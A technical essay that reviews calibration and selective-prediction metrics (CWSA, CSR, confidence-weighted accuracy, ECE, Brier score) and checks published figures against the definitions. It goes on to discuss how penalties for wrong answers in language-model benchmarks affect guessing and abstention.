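Seen this way, CWSA's ranking is more reasonable than it looks. At a threshold of 0.90, the overconfident model gives all 1,000 answers and gets 943 right. The calibrated model withholds 651 answers, about 91% of which were right. If a hospital assigns a loss of 0.9 to accepting a wrong answer and 0.1 to withholding a right one, its average loss is 0.051 with the overconfident model and 0.065 with the calibrated one.

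But an operator who sets thresholds by coverage would choose differently. When each model answers about 35% of inputs, the calibrated model is wrong on 1.6% of its answers and the overconfident one on 5.2%. The simulation compares good ranking and poor calibration with poor ranking and good calibration, and CWSA rewards the second combination. That preference is defensible for some users, but it is the opposite of what Shahnazari and colleagues report.

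They also misread the decline in the overconfident model's scores. CWSA falls from 0.797 at a threshold of 0.50 to 0.494 at 0.90, which they take as a sign that confident errors increasingly dominate the accepted answers. But coverage is 100% at each of these thresholds, so the accepted answers are the same and only their weights change. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 has a weight of 0.9 at a threshold of 0.50, but a weight of 0.5 at a threshold of 0.90. Even if a model were always right and always stated a confidence of 0.95, its CWSA would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. CWSA values at different thresholds are therefore not comparable.

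### Entries that contradict the definition

Some of the printed numbers cannot be right. Subtracting CWSA from CWSA+ leaves only the weights of wrong answers:

$$\text{CWSA+} - \text{CWSA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{accepted}} w_i\,(1-y_i) \;\leq\; \text{selective risk}.$$

At a threshold of 0.99, the calibrated model has a selective accuracy of 1.000 on 57 accepted answers. Since none of these answers is wrong, CWSA and CWSA+ must be equal, but the paper reports 0.0289 for CWSA and 0.5073 for CWSA+. The same inequality fails in eight of the 14 rows for the two models.

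The most likely cause is that the program divided the sum for CWSA by all 1,000 inputs but the sum for CWSA+ by only the accepted answers. Multiplying 0.5073 by the coverage of 0.057 gives exactly 0.0289. This also roughly explains the overconfident model's last two rows and the results for random guessing. With evenly spread confidences and an accuracy of one third, CWSA as defined should be about −0.17 at every threshold. The printed values shrink from −0.11 at a threshold of 0.50 to −0.026 at 0.90, close to −0.17 times the coverage.

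It doesn't explain the calibrated model's CWSA of 0.320 at a threshold of 0.90, which is too low for one denominator and too high for the other. That model's reported AURC of 0.002 is also impossible, since the selective accuracies in the table imply about 0.02. The corrected value is still well below 0.054, so the AURC ranking doesn't change. The text also gives the overconfident model a CWSA of 0.221 at a threshold of 0.99, but the table gives 0.043.

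If the CWSA+ column is correct, we can use it to bound what CWSA should have been. The calibrated model would then lead at the three highest thresholds and the overconfident model at the other four. With correct arithmetic, the case for CWSA would have been somewhat stronger, but still mixed.

### Tests that are missing

None of the experiments uses out-of-distribution, adversarial or shifted data, so they don't test the complaint about those three fields. Shahnazari and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas assume calibrated confidences, and that unfamiliar data may require recalibration first.

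Applying CWSA there would have been easy. If Models A and B receive the five unfamiliar inputs from the out-of-distribution example, each accepts four of them at a threshold of 0.50. All four are silent failures, and CWSA falls from 0.332 to 0.163 for A and from 0.328 to 0.160 for B. Under the attack that moves confidences by up to 0.12, each model accepts only one answer at a threshold of 0.90, which is wrong, so selective risk is 1 for both. CWSA is −1 for Model A, whose error now has full confidence, and −0.2 for Model B.

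The comparison also leaves out AUGRC, which *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* reports alongside AURC. The printed coverages and accuracies give an estimated AUGRC of about 0.016 for the calibrated model and 0.027 for the overconfident one, so this metric would also have favored the model with the better ranking.

Later work has not yet filled these gaps. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) lists CWSA and CWSA+ among recent alternatives to ECE, but only in one neutral sentence.

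### What is worth keeping

CWSA weights each answer using only that answer's confidence and the threshold, whereas under AURC an error's weight depends on its rank among all the answers. A hospital can therefore add up CWSA's credits and penalties by ward or diagnosis to see where a bad score comes from. For example, Model A's score of −0.133 at a threshold of 0.90 is the sum of −0.300 for the error at 0.99 confidence and +0.167 for the correct answer at 0.95.

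A different pair of credits would keep this property without rewarding exaggeration. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) provides most of what is needed to choose them. It averages the loss from decisions over a limited range of thresholds, whereas the Brier score averages over all of them, and proves that the resulting score is proper but not strictly proper.

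The range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Guidelines differ on whether to recommend drugs to prevent breast cancer above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict this risk. One that they had tuned for a threshold of 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three) but the best score over the range from 1.66% to 3% (0.000545, against 0.000662).

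The repair that follows is an inference from their approach, not something they propose. Take the users whose average cost the Brier score measures, but spread their values of $t$ evenly from $\tau$ to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Compared with withholding an answer, each user with $t$ below $c$ gains $1-t$ by accepting it if it is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. Integrating from $\tau$ to $c$, and scaling so that a fully confident right answer earns 1, gives

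$$\text{right: } 1-\left(\frac{1-c}{1-\tau}\right)^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } -\frac{c^2-\tau^2}{(1-\tau)^2}, \qquad \text{abstain: } 0.$$

The expected credit changes with $c$ at the rate $2(p-c)/(1-\tau)^2$. The best choice is therefore to state $p$ itself when $p$ is above the threshold and to abstain when it is below. As $c$ approaches 1, the reward for a right answer levels off while the penalty for an error keeps growing. At a threshold of 0.90, a fully confident right answer scores 1 and a fully confident error scores −19.

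The total should also be divided by the number of all inputs, answered or not, so that abstaining on a right answer can never raise the score. At a threshold of 0.50, Model A then scores 0.283 and Model B scores 0.275. At 0.90, Model A scores −1.626 and Model B scores 0.174, because Model A loses 17 points for its single error at 0.99 confidence. Penalties this large make the score sensitive to mislabeled data, as AURC and log loss are.

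With $\tau = 0$, these credits match a reward that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* by averaging over all thresholds. The paper also uses a simpler rule for one known threshold, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention, and $-\tau/(1-\tau)$ for a wrong answer, whatever its confidence.

The two rules rank Models A and B differently at a threshold of 0.75. Model B scores higher on the repaired score (0.220 against −0.388) because that score includes stricter users who would still accept Model A's error at 0.99. Model A scores higher on the simpler rule, again averaged over all inputs (0.2 against −0.2), because it makes one error at that threshold and Model B makes two. An operator who is sure of the threshold needs only the simpler rule. Giving extra weight to confidence makes sense when the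 threshold may still rise, or when people stop checking answers that look certain.

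## Confidence-weighted accuracy and the Calibrated Size Ratio

The repaired version of CWSA still limits the penalty for a single error. In May 2026, Martin-Maroto and colleagues proposed the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR), whose penalty has no upper limit. CSR needs no threshold and tests whether a model makes confident errors more often than its stated confidences allow. They pair it with confidence-weighted accuracy (cwA), which measures whether the confidences help tell right answers from wrong ones, and recommend the pair over expected calibration error (ECE).

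### What ECE leaves out

For $N$ answers, with $c_i$ and $y_i$ as before, and with $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ as the share of right answers and the mean confidence in bin $m$, the formula for ECE is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m\Big|\sum_{i\in B_m}(y_i-c_i)\Big|.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped popularize it, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still describes it as the metric papers commonly report.

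The binning rule can change which model looks better. With ten equal-width bins, ECE is 0.304 for Model A and 0.246 for Model B if a confidence on a boundary, such as 0.90, goes into the higher bin. If it goes into the lower bin, ECE is 0.244 for Model A and 0.336 for Model B, so Model A looks better.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues think ECE has a more basic problem than binning. If a model's confidence is 0.55 and its accuracy is 50%, its error rate is 50% instead of the expected 45%, or about a tenth higher. If its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 90%, it makes twice as many errors as expected. ECE treats both as a gap of 0.05.

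ECE also barely increases after a single error, however confident the answer. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.80 and gets 800 right, so its ECE is zero. It then gives one more answer with a confidence of 0.999999 and gets it wrong. A calibrated model would make such an error once in a million answers at that confidence, but ECE rises only to 0.001, just under $1/N$. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any data set with at least one wrong answer, there are confidences that keep ECE below $1/N$ and make CSR arbitrarily large.

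Older variants of ECE deal with this only partly. *On Mixup Training* (2019) counts only overconfident bins and multiplies each gap by the bin's mean confidence, but an error alone in its bin still adds less than $1/N$. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, so it would reflect the extra answer, but *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves this metric out because bins with few answers can make it unstable.

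ECE detects overconfidence when it is common, but misses very confident errors when there are only a few. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of culturally specific questions, most language models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence, and even the best-calibrated model had an ECE of 34%. Jev gave 877 of its 1,273 answers a probability of at least 0.90, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues overgeneralize when they write that low-confidence bins hold the most answers and therefore dominate ECE.

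### The Calibrated Size Ratio

CSR divides each error by the error rate that the model's confidence implied:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1-y_i}{1-c_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-c_i}.$$

A calibrated model gets a fraction $1-c$ of its answers with confidence $c$ wrong, and each wrong answer adds $1/(1-c)$ to the sum. The average contribution per answer is therefore $(1-c)/(1-c) = 1$ at every confidence, so CSR is 1, apart from chance variation in a finite sample. For a model that isn't calibrated, the average contribution at each confidence is the actual error rate divided by the stated error rate $1-c$. In the examples above, this is 1.11 at a confidence of 0.55 and 2 at a confidence of 0.95.

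Model A's two errors contribute 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.45 = 2.2. A calibrated model makes one error per 100 answers given with confidence 0.99, and one per 2.2 answers given with confidence 0.55, so we would expect these two errors in about 102 answers. Model A gave only ten, so its CSR is 10.22. A CSR of 10 means that the errors would be typical of a calibrated data set ten times as large. Model B's errors contribute 5 and 4, for a CSR of 0.90. In the example with 1,001 answers, the CSR is 1,000.

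Inflating the confidences raises CSR. The rescaling $0.9 + c/10$, which left failure AUROC unchanged and improved Model A's CWSA, divides every $1-c$ by 10. This raises Model A's CSR to 102.2 and Model B's to 9.0.

The target CSR is 1, and a lower value is no better, because a model can always lower its expected CSR by stating lower confidence. A CSR of 1 also does not prove that a model is calibrated, because calibration errors at different confidence levels can cancel. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets them all right, then gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 and gets them all wrong. Its CSR is exactly 1, while its ECE is 0.30. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this cancellation by estimating overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

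### Confidence-weighted accuracy

A model that gives every answer the same confidence can still have a CSR of 1, like the share-price classifier that always states 0.95. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore add cwA, the share of all stated confidence that falls on right answers:

$$\text{cwA} = \frac{\sum_i c_i y_i}{\sum_i c_i} = \text{acc} + \frac{\text{Cov}(c, y)}{\bar{c}}.$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the mean confidence. The second form shows that cwA exceeds accuracy when right answers have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. If all confidences are equal, the covariance is zero and cwA equals accuracy. If every right answer has confidence 1 and every wrong answer has confidence 0, cwA is 1.

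Models A and B have cwA of 6.20/7.74 = 0.801 and 6.19/7.74 = 0.800. Both values are almost equal to accuracy, so by this measure neither model's confidences are informative. Only CSR distinguishes model A, which made an error at 0.99 confidence, from model B (10.22 versus 0.90), so there is reason to report CSR alongside cwA.

But a model can raise its cwA without learning anything. The score averages right and wrong answers weighted by confidence, so a model scores highest by putting nearly all the weight on its surest answers. Suppose Model B keeps its four highest confidences and lowers the other six to 0.01. Its cwA rises from 0.800 to 0.995, although four of those six answers are right. CSR doesn't reveal the problem, because it falls to 0.20, which Martin-Maroto and colleagues would count as safe. ECE rises to 0.425, which shows that the new confidences are poorly calibrated.

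They extend the same weighting to precision, recall and other standard measures, including AUC. For each class, ordinary AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn member of the class gets a higher score for that class than a randomly drawn non-member. Confidence-weighted AUC (cwAUC) draws both items with probability proportional to the confidence in their predicted classes, so each pair has a weight $w_{ij} = c_i c_j$. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a pair in the right order, 0 for one in the wrong order and one half for a tie, then

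$$\text{cwAUC} - \text{AUC} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_{ij}, z_{ij})}{\mathbb{E}[w_{ij}]}.$$

We can apply the same weights to pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Models A and B both have a failure AUROC of 0.5, but with the weights they score 0.36 and 0.60, because Model A's error at 0.99 confidence counts for more than its error at 0.55.

The difference between cwAUC and AUC is a doubtful measure of the value that calibration adds, which is how Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret it. Halving every confidence would ruin a calibrated model's calibration but leave cwA and cwAUC unchanged, because both depend only on the relative weights. In their own simulations, cwAUC exceeded AUC for nine of ten confidence distributions when the model was calibrated, nine or ten when it was underconfident, and eight in one of the overconfident cases.

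### How surprising is Model A?

Even a calibrated model's CSR will vary by chance, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues derive a test. Each answer contributes 0 with probability $c$ and $1/(1-c)$ with probability $1-c$. That gives a mean of 1 and a variance of $c/(1-c)$, so

$$\sigma_{\text{CSR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{CSR}-1}{\sigma_{\text{CSR}}}.$$

They look up $z$ in the normal distribution and call the result, $\Phi(z)$, the probability that the confidences are risky. In their tables, it is zero whenever CSR is below 1. One minus this figure is the chance that a calibrated model would do as badly, which is different from the chance that this model is calibrated.

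For Model A, $\sigma_{\text{CSR}}$ is 1.21 and $z$ is 7.6. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 7.6 standard deviations about once in 80 trillion draws, so ten answers alone would be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence.

A calibrated model gets the 0.99 answer wrong 1% of the time. Its CSR then reaches Model A's if it makes at least one other error, which has a 93.5% chance at these confidences. If it gets the 0.99 answer right, its CSR can't exceed 5.7 even if all its other answers are wrong. The exact probability of a CSR at least as high as Model A's is therefore 0.01 × 0.935, or about 1 in 107. That is decent evidence, but it is equivalent to a $z$ of about 2.35, far below 7.6.

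With more answers, one can estimate the same probability by simulation, marking each answer wrong with probability $1-c_i$, computing CSR, and repeating this many times. Martin-Maroto and colleagues consider it an advantage that their test needs no simulation, but this simulation takes little compute and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

A rougher check also requires no simulation. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) tests calibration with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the model is calibrated. An e-value is like a gambler's return from betting against the model at the odds its confidences imply. A bet that an answer with confidence $c$ is wrong returns $1/(1-c)$ times the stake if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right, which is one term of CSR. CSR averages these terms, so it is the return from spreading a stake equally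 over all the answers. Because an average of e-values is also an e-value, a calibrated model reaches a CSR of $x$ or more with probability at most $1/x$, however few answers there are. For Model A, this limit is 0.098.

The limit is conservative. In a test on credit card defaults by Martin-Maroto and colleagues, CSR was 1.35, more than eight standard deviations above 1, but the limit was only 0.74.

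A larger test set also does not always make the normal approximation valid. Ma and Wang (2018) show in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* that an average in which each item is divided by a probability approaches a normal distribution only if very small probabilities are rare enough. In CSR, the small probability is $1-c$. Two of Martin-Maroto and colleagues' ten synthetic distributions, "Skew High" and "Bimodal", contain so many nearly certain answers that the variance is infinite. For Skew High, the average $\sigma_{\text{CSR}}$ was 11.7 with 100 answers and still 10.1 with 100,000. For "Skew Low", where most confidences are near zero, it fell from 0.050 to 0.0016 over the same range.

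### False alarms and missed alarms

The synthetic tests combine the ten confidence distributions with eight rules for how often an answer is right: one calibrated, three underconfident, three overconfident, and one where the answer is right half the time regardless of confidence. Under the calibrated rule, every alarm is false. Each of the first three rows below covers 1,000 data sets.

| Answers per data set | CSR more than 1σ above 1 | CSR more than 3σ above 1 |
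|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.6% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Normal distribution | 15.9% | 0.13% |

The test gives too few mild alarms and, overall, about four times as many severe ones as it should. One would expect this if CSR is usually a little below 1 and occasionally far above it.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues also report near-perfect sensitivity. With 1,000 answers per data set, the average risk probability was at least 87% under every overconfident rule and at most 42% under the calibrated one. But even the mildest overconfident rule was severe, with answers at a stated confidence of 0.75 right only half the time and those at 0.99 wrong 10% of the time. Even so, for the Bimodal distribution, CSR exceeded 1 by more than one standard deviation in only 68% of data sets, and by more than three in 30%. Nearly certain answers increase $\sigma_{\text{CSR}}$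 even when they are right, which makes real overconfidence harder to detect.

The real data consist of 15 data sets, ten with two classes and five with more. Martin-Maroto and colleagues used XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They tested its raw probabilities and two standard ways of recalibrating them on separate data: Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function.

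| Confidences | Average cwA | Data sets above 1σ | Data sets above 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.876 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.884 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Platt scaling | 0.879 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Platt scaling appears to have worked better here than the paper reports. Even if all 15 data sets were calibrated, about two would exceed one standard deviation by chance. Three did, and one of them, wine quality, has identical results in all three rows because some classes were too rare to recalibrate. According to the text, raw probabilities have a higher cwA than Platt scaling but more risk. The table shows that Platt scaling has the higher cwA, so it improved both cwA and risk.

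However, some of its safety comes from understating confidence. On handwritten digits the risk probability was zero, but its CSR was 0.57, nearly six standard deviations below 1, and ECE rose from 0.0025 to 0.0095.

### Complete certainty and wrong labels

Isotonic regression did badly because it can assign a confidence of exactly 1. If the highest-scoring cases in the calibration data all belong to the predicted class, new cases with similar scores get a confidence of 1. One error among them makes CSR infinite, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues capped all confidences at $1-10^{-8}$.

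The size of CSR then depends mostly on the cap. On the breast cancer data, the classifier got three of 114 cases wrong, all with confidence at the cap, so CSR was 2.6 million. With a cap of 0.9999, CSR would have been 263. On the diabetes data, CSR was 649,352, and all but 1.4 of that came from one of the 154 cases.

The alarm is justified because, as Henzi and colleagues note, a single error made with complete certainty is enough to reject calibration. ECE can miss such an error. On census income data, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.030 to 0.012 while CSR rose from 0.95 to 33,202. On the breast cancer data, however, ECE did get worse, from 0.025 to 0.045. An evaluator who relied on ECE could easily choose isotonic regression, which had the best ECE in 18 of 20 comparisons in *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025).

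Log loss also has no upper limit and calls for similar caution. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers on two-class tabular data. On average, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7% but slightly raised log loss. Venn–Abers predictors and beta calibration lowered both, reducing log loss by about 14%. The paper also ranked the classifiers by a metric related to ECE, and a baseline that gives every case the same probability had the best average rank.

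In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) judge recalibration methods by how much they improve a proper scoring rule, which also penalizes a method for making the probabilities less informative. In nearly 2,000 experiments, smooth calibration functions did better than binning methods. So the errors at complete certainty are a reason to choose a different recalibration method rather than to give up recalibration.

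CSR is also sensitive to labeling errors. If Model A's answer at 0.99 was right and the label wrong, correcting the label lowers its CSR from 10.22 to 0.22. In a larger test, suppose 1% of labels are wrong and a model's answers at 0.999 are right 99.9% of the time. About 1.1% of those answers will be marked wrong, 11 times the 0.1% implied by their confidence, and collecting more data with the same labeling errors won't help. A lower cap on confidence would limit the effect, but a calibrated model's expected CSR would then be below 1, which could hide some real overconfidence. Before treating a high CSR as a fault in the model, an evaluator should recheck the labels of the few errors that produce most of it.

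## Language models scored with penalties for wrong answers

CSR needs a confidence score for every answer, but a language model usually returns only text, which most benchmarks mark right or wrong. "I don't know" therefore scores zero, the same as a mistake. In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading encourages models to guess when they are unsure, as many exams encourage students to.

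Suppose a right answer gets one point and a wrong answer or an abstention gets none. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then gets $p$ points on average, so a model should guess even when it is 1% sure. Developers use such scores to help choose training methods and finished models, so the incentive to guess carries over into the models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks reviewed in the preprint gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies out of ten. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some made-up facts may score 5 or 6.

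*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 points | −56.2 points |

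The o4-mini model has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining rather than knowing less.

More capable models will still have an incentive to guess, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as when someone was born if they never published their birthday. Kalai and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

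### A stated threshold

Their remedy is to state a threshold $t$ in the prompt and tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. This is the rule that Wu and colleagues used as a training reward for a known threshold. The expected mark for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for 0.75, which must be a slip.) At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

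Chow reached the same answering rule for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. With a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and $d$ for a rejection, answering has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the machine should answer when $1-p < d$, or $p > 1-d$. Subtracting each mark in the scheme with threshold $t$ from the full mark of 1 gives 0 for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and $1/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Multiplying by $1-t$ turns these into 0, $1-t$ and 1, which match Chow's penalties when $d = 1-t$.

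The marks can take other forms without changing the rule:

| Form | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | $-t/(1-t)$ |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | $t$ | 0 |
| Right minus $t$ | $1-t$ | 0 | $-t$ |

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance tests. For language models, *Why language models hallucinate* proposes that evaluators state the confidence threshold in each question, and that they do this in existing benchmarks instead of building separate tests for hallucination. A single model can then be the best at every threshold. If the threshold were hidden, the model would have to guess how cautious to be, and the right level of caution for one threshold is wrong for another.

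Suppose Models A and B each answer when their confidence is at least $t$.

| Threshold | Penalty | A, right and wrong | B, right and wrong | A, total | B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 8 and 1 | 7 and 2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 5 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 | −7 | 3 |

The verdict reverses between 0.75 and 0.90. At 0.75, Model B would do better to abstain on everything, and at 0.90 Model A would.

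### From one threshold to all of them

An evaluator who doesn't know the threshold can average over all of them. The form "right minus $t$" then leads back to the Brier score. Each mark is what a perfect decision would earn ($1-t$ if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) minus the loss from accepting a wrong answer or withholding a right one. That is the hospital's loss from the discussion of proper scoring rules, and it averages half the Brier score over all thresholds. The average mark is therefore

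$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy} - \text{Brier}).$$

The average therefore ranks two models with the same accuracy in the same order as the Brier score does. It is 0.310 for Model A and 0.309 for Model B, so the two are nearly tied, as before.

At any one threshold, the three forms of the marks rank systems identically, but their averages over thresholds can rank systems differently. The penalty form is "right minus $t$" divided by $1-t$, so it gives strict thresholds far more weight. For an answer with confidence $c$, its average over all thresholds is $c$ if the answer is right and $c + \ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. This average is also a strictly proper rule, and it puts no limit on the loss from a single confident error. Under it, Model A averages 0.23 per question and Model B 0.47. A benchmark that reports one average over several stated penalties has to choose a form, and that choice can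 change which system ranks first.

### Benchmarks with penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on four leading models of early 2026. They had each model answer twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. The table shows mean SimpleQA scores without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
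|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under plain accuracy but raises it when wrong answers carry a penalty of 1. This happens even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the penalty in the prompt mostly helps the models without the check, because they can then choose to abstain. The small gains in the third column of scores come from a different procedure, in which the models had to answer, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

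At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The prompt presented the scoring as a reward for abstaining, which the researchers expected models to understand more easily.

Some published scores already subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The main index of AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same scoring. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including those where the model declined to answer. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% in April 2026, then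 the highest on that test, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. It therefore answered roughly 38% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of about 19 points out of 100. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, its score would be about −57.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 is better than zero, but it doesn't suit every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented load limit for an elevator. They also concede that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so a test that includes one may not show how a model behaves in everyday use.

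### Do models obey the stated penalty?

A model may abstain more under a stated rule because it compares its confidence with $t$, or because the prompt mentions abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the two explanations. The main tests in this November study used four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each saved at three stages of its later training, for a total of 12 versions. The study varied the threshold and whether the prompt had a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

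| Prompt | No rule | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at each threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not increase abstention, which fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models also declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence in the answer. In the worst case, these reversals affected 40% of the questions.

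Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the line either, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line. A model could also abstain on nearly everything because it gave almost none of its answers an even chance of being right, but those estimates would have been too low. After Moon recalibrated the models' confidence against graded answers, 46% of the questions met a confidence threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right.

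In another test, the prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, gave the rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. The study's measure gives 1 to a model that follows the rule perfectly and 0 to one that ignores the threshold. The 12 small models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the stated threshold hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

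The result may not hold for the strongest models. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, such models did abstain more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough at the two highest thresholds.

Larger commercial models can ignore a stated penalty too. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies $2p - 1 > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$. Raising the penalty to 100 moves this threshold to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini abstained on 47.4% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48.1% under the original penalty. The model did respond to the reward for abstaining, but it was far from maximizing its expected score. When that reward was 40, abstaining always scored higher than answering, yet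 the published rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered about 43% of the questions.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found something similar with mathematics questions from which they had removed the right option. A right choice would have earned 4 marks, and they varied the penalty for a wrong one from 0.5 to 2. On questions that a model had reliably solved with the right option present, the share of invalid choices changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Telling the models to abstain if no option was valid had a much larger effect, cutting Gemini 3.0 Flash's share from 31.2% to 9.1%. However, this is weaker evidence that models fail to follow the scoring rule, because a model that detects the missing answer should abstain at any of these penalties, and one that doesn't may be confident enough to answer at all of them.

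### Are the abstentions well aimed?

A model can cut its errors simply by answering less. To find out whether it abstains on the right questions, someone has to know what it would have answered. Zong and colleagues therefore force a second guess: after every abstention, they ask the model for its best answer anyway and mark it. They then calculate the share of wrong answers that the model had withheld and the share of right answers that it had given, and subtract one from the sum:

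$$J = \frac{\text{wrong answers withheld}}{\text{all wrong answers}} + \frac{\text{right answers given}}{\text{all right answers}} - 1.$$

$J$ equals TPR minus FPR, which is how far a point on the failure ROC curve lies above the diagonal. Abstaining at random gives a $J$ of zero on average. At a threshold of 0.90, $J$ is 3/8 for Model B and −1/4 for Model A. Model A's value is negative because it withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

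I-CALM is a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, states the payoffs, and adds five principles on topics such as truthfulness and humility. The table compares I-CALM with a simple threshold on stated confidence that gives the same coverage, using questions about facts that are often obscure.

| Model | Coverage | $J$, plain threshold | $J$, I-CALM | Right among answers given, I-CALM |
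|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 0.482 | 0.444 | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 0.328 | 0.380 | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 0.275 | 0.490 | 48.5% |

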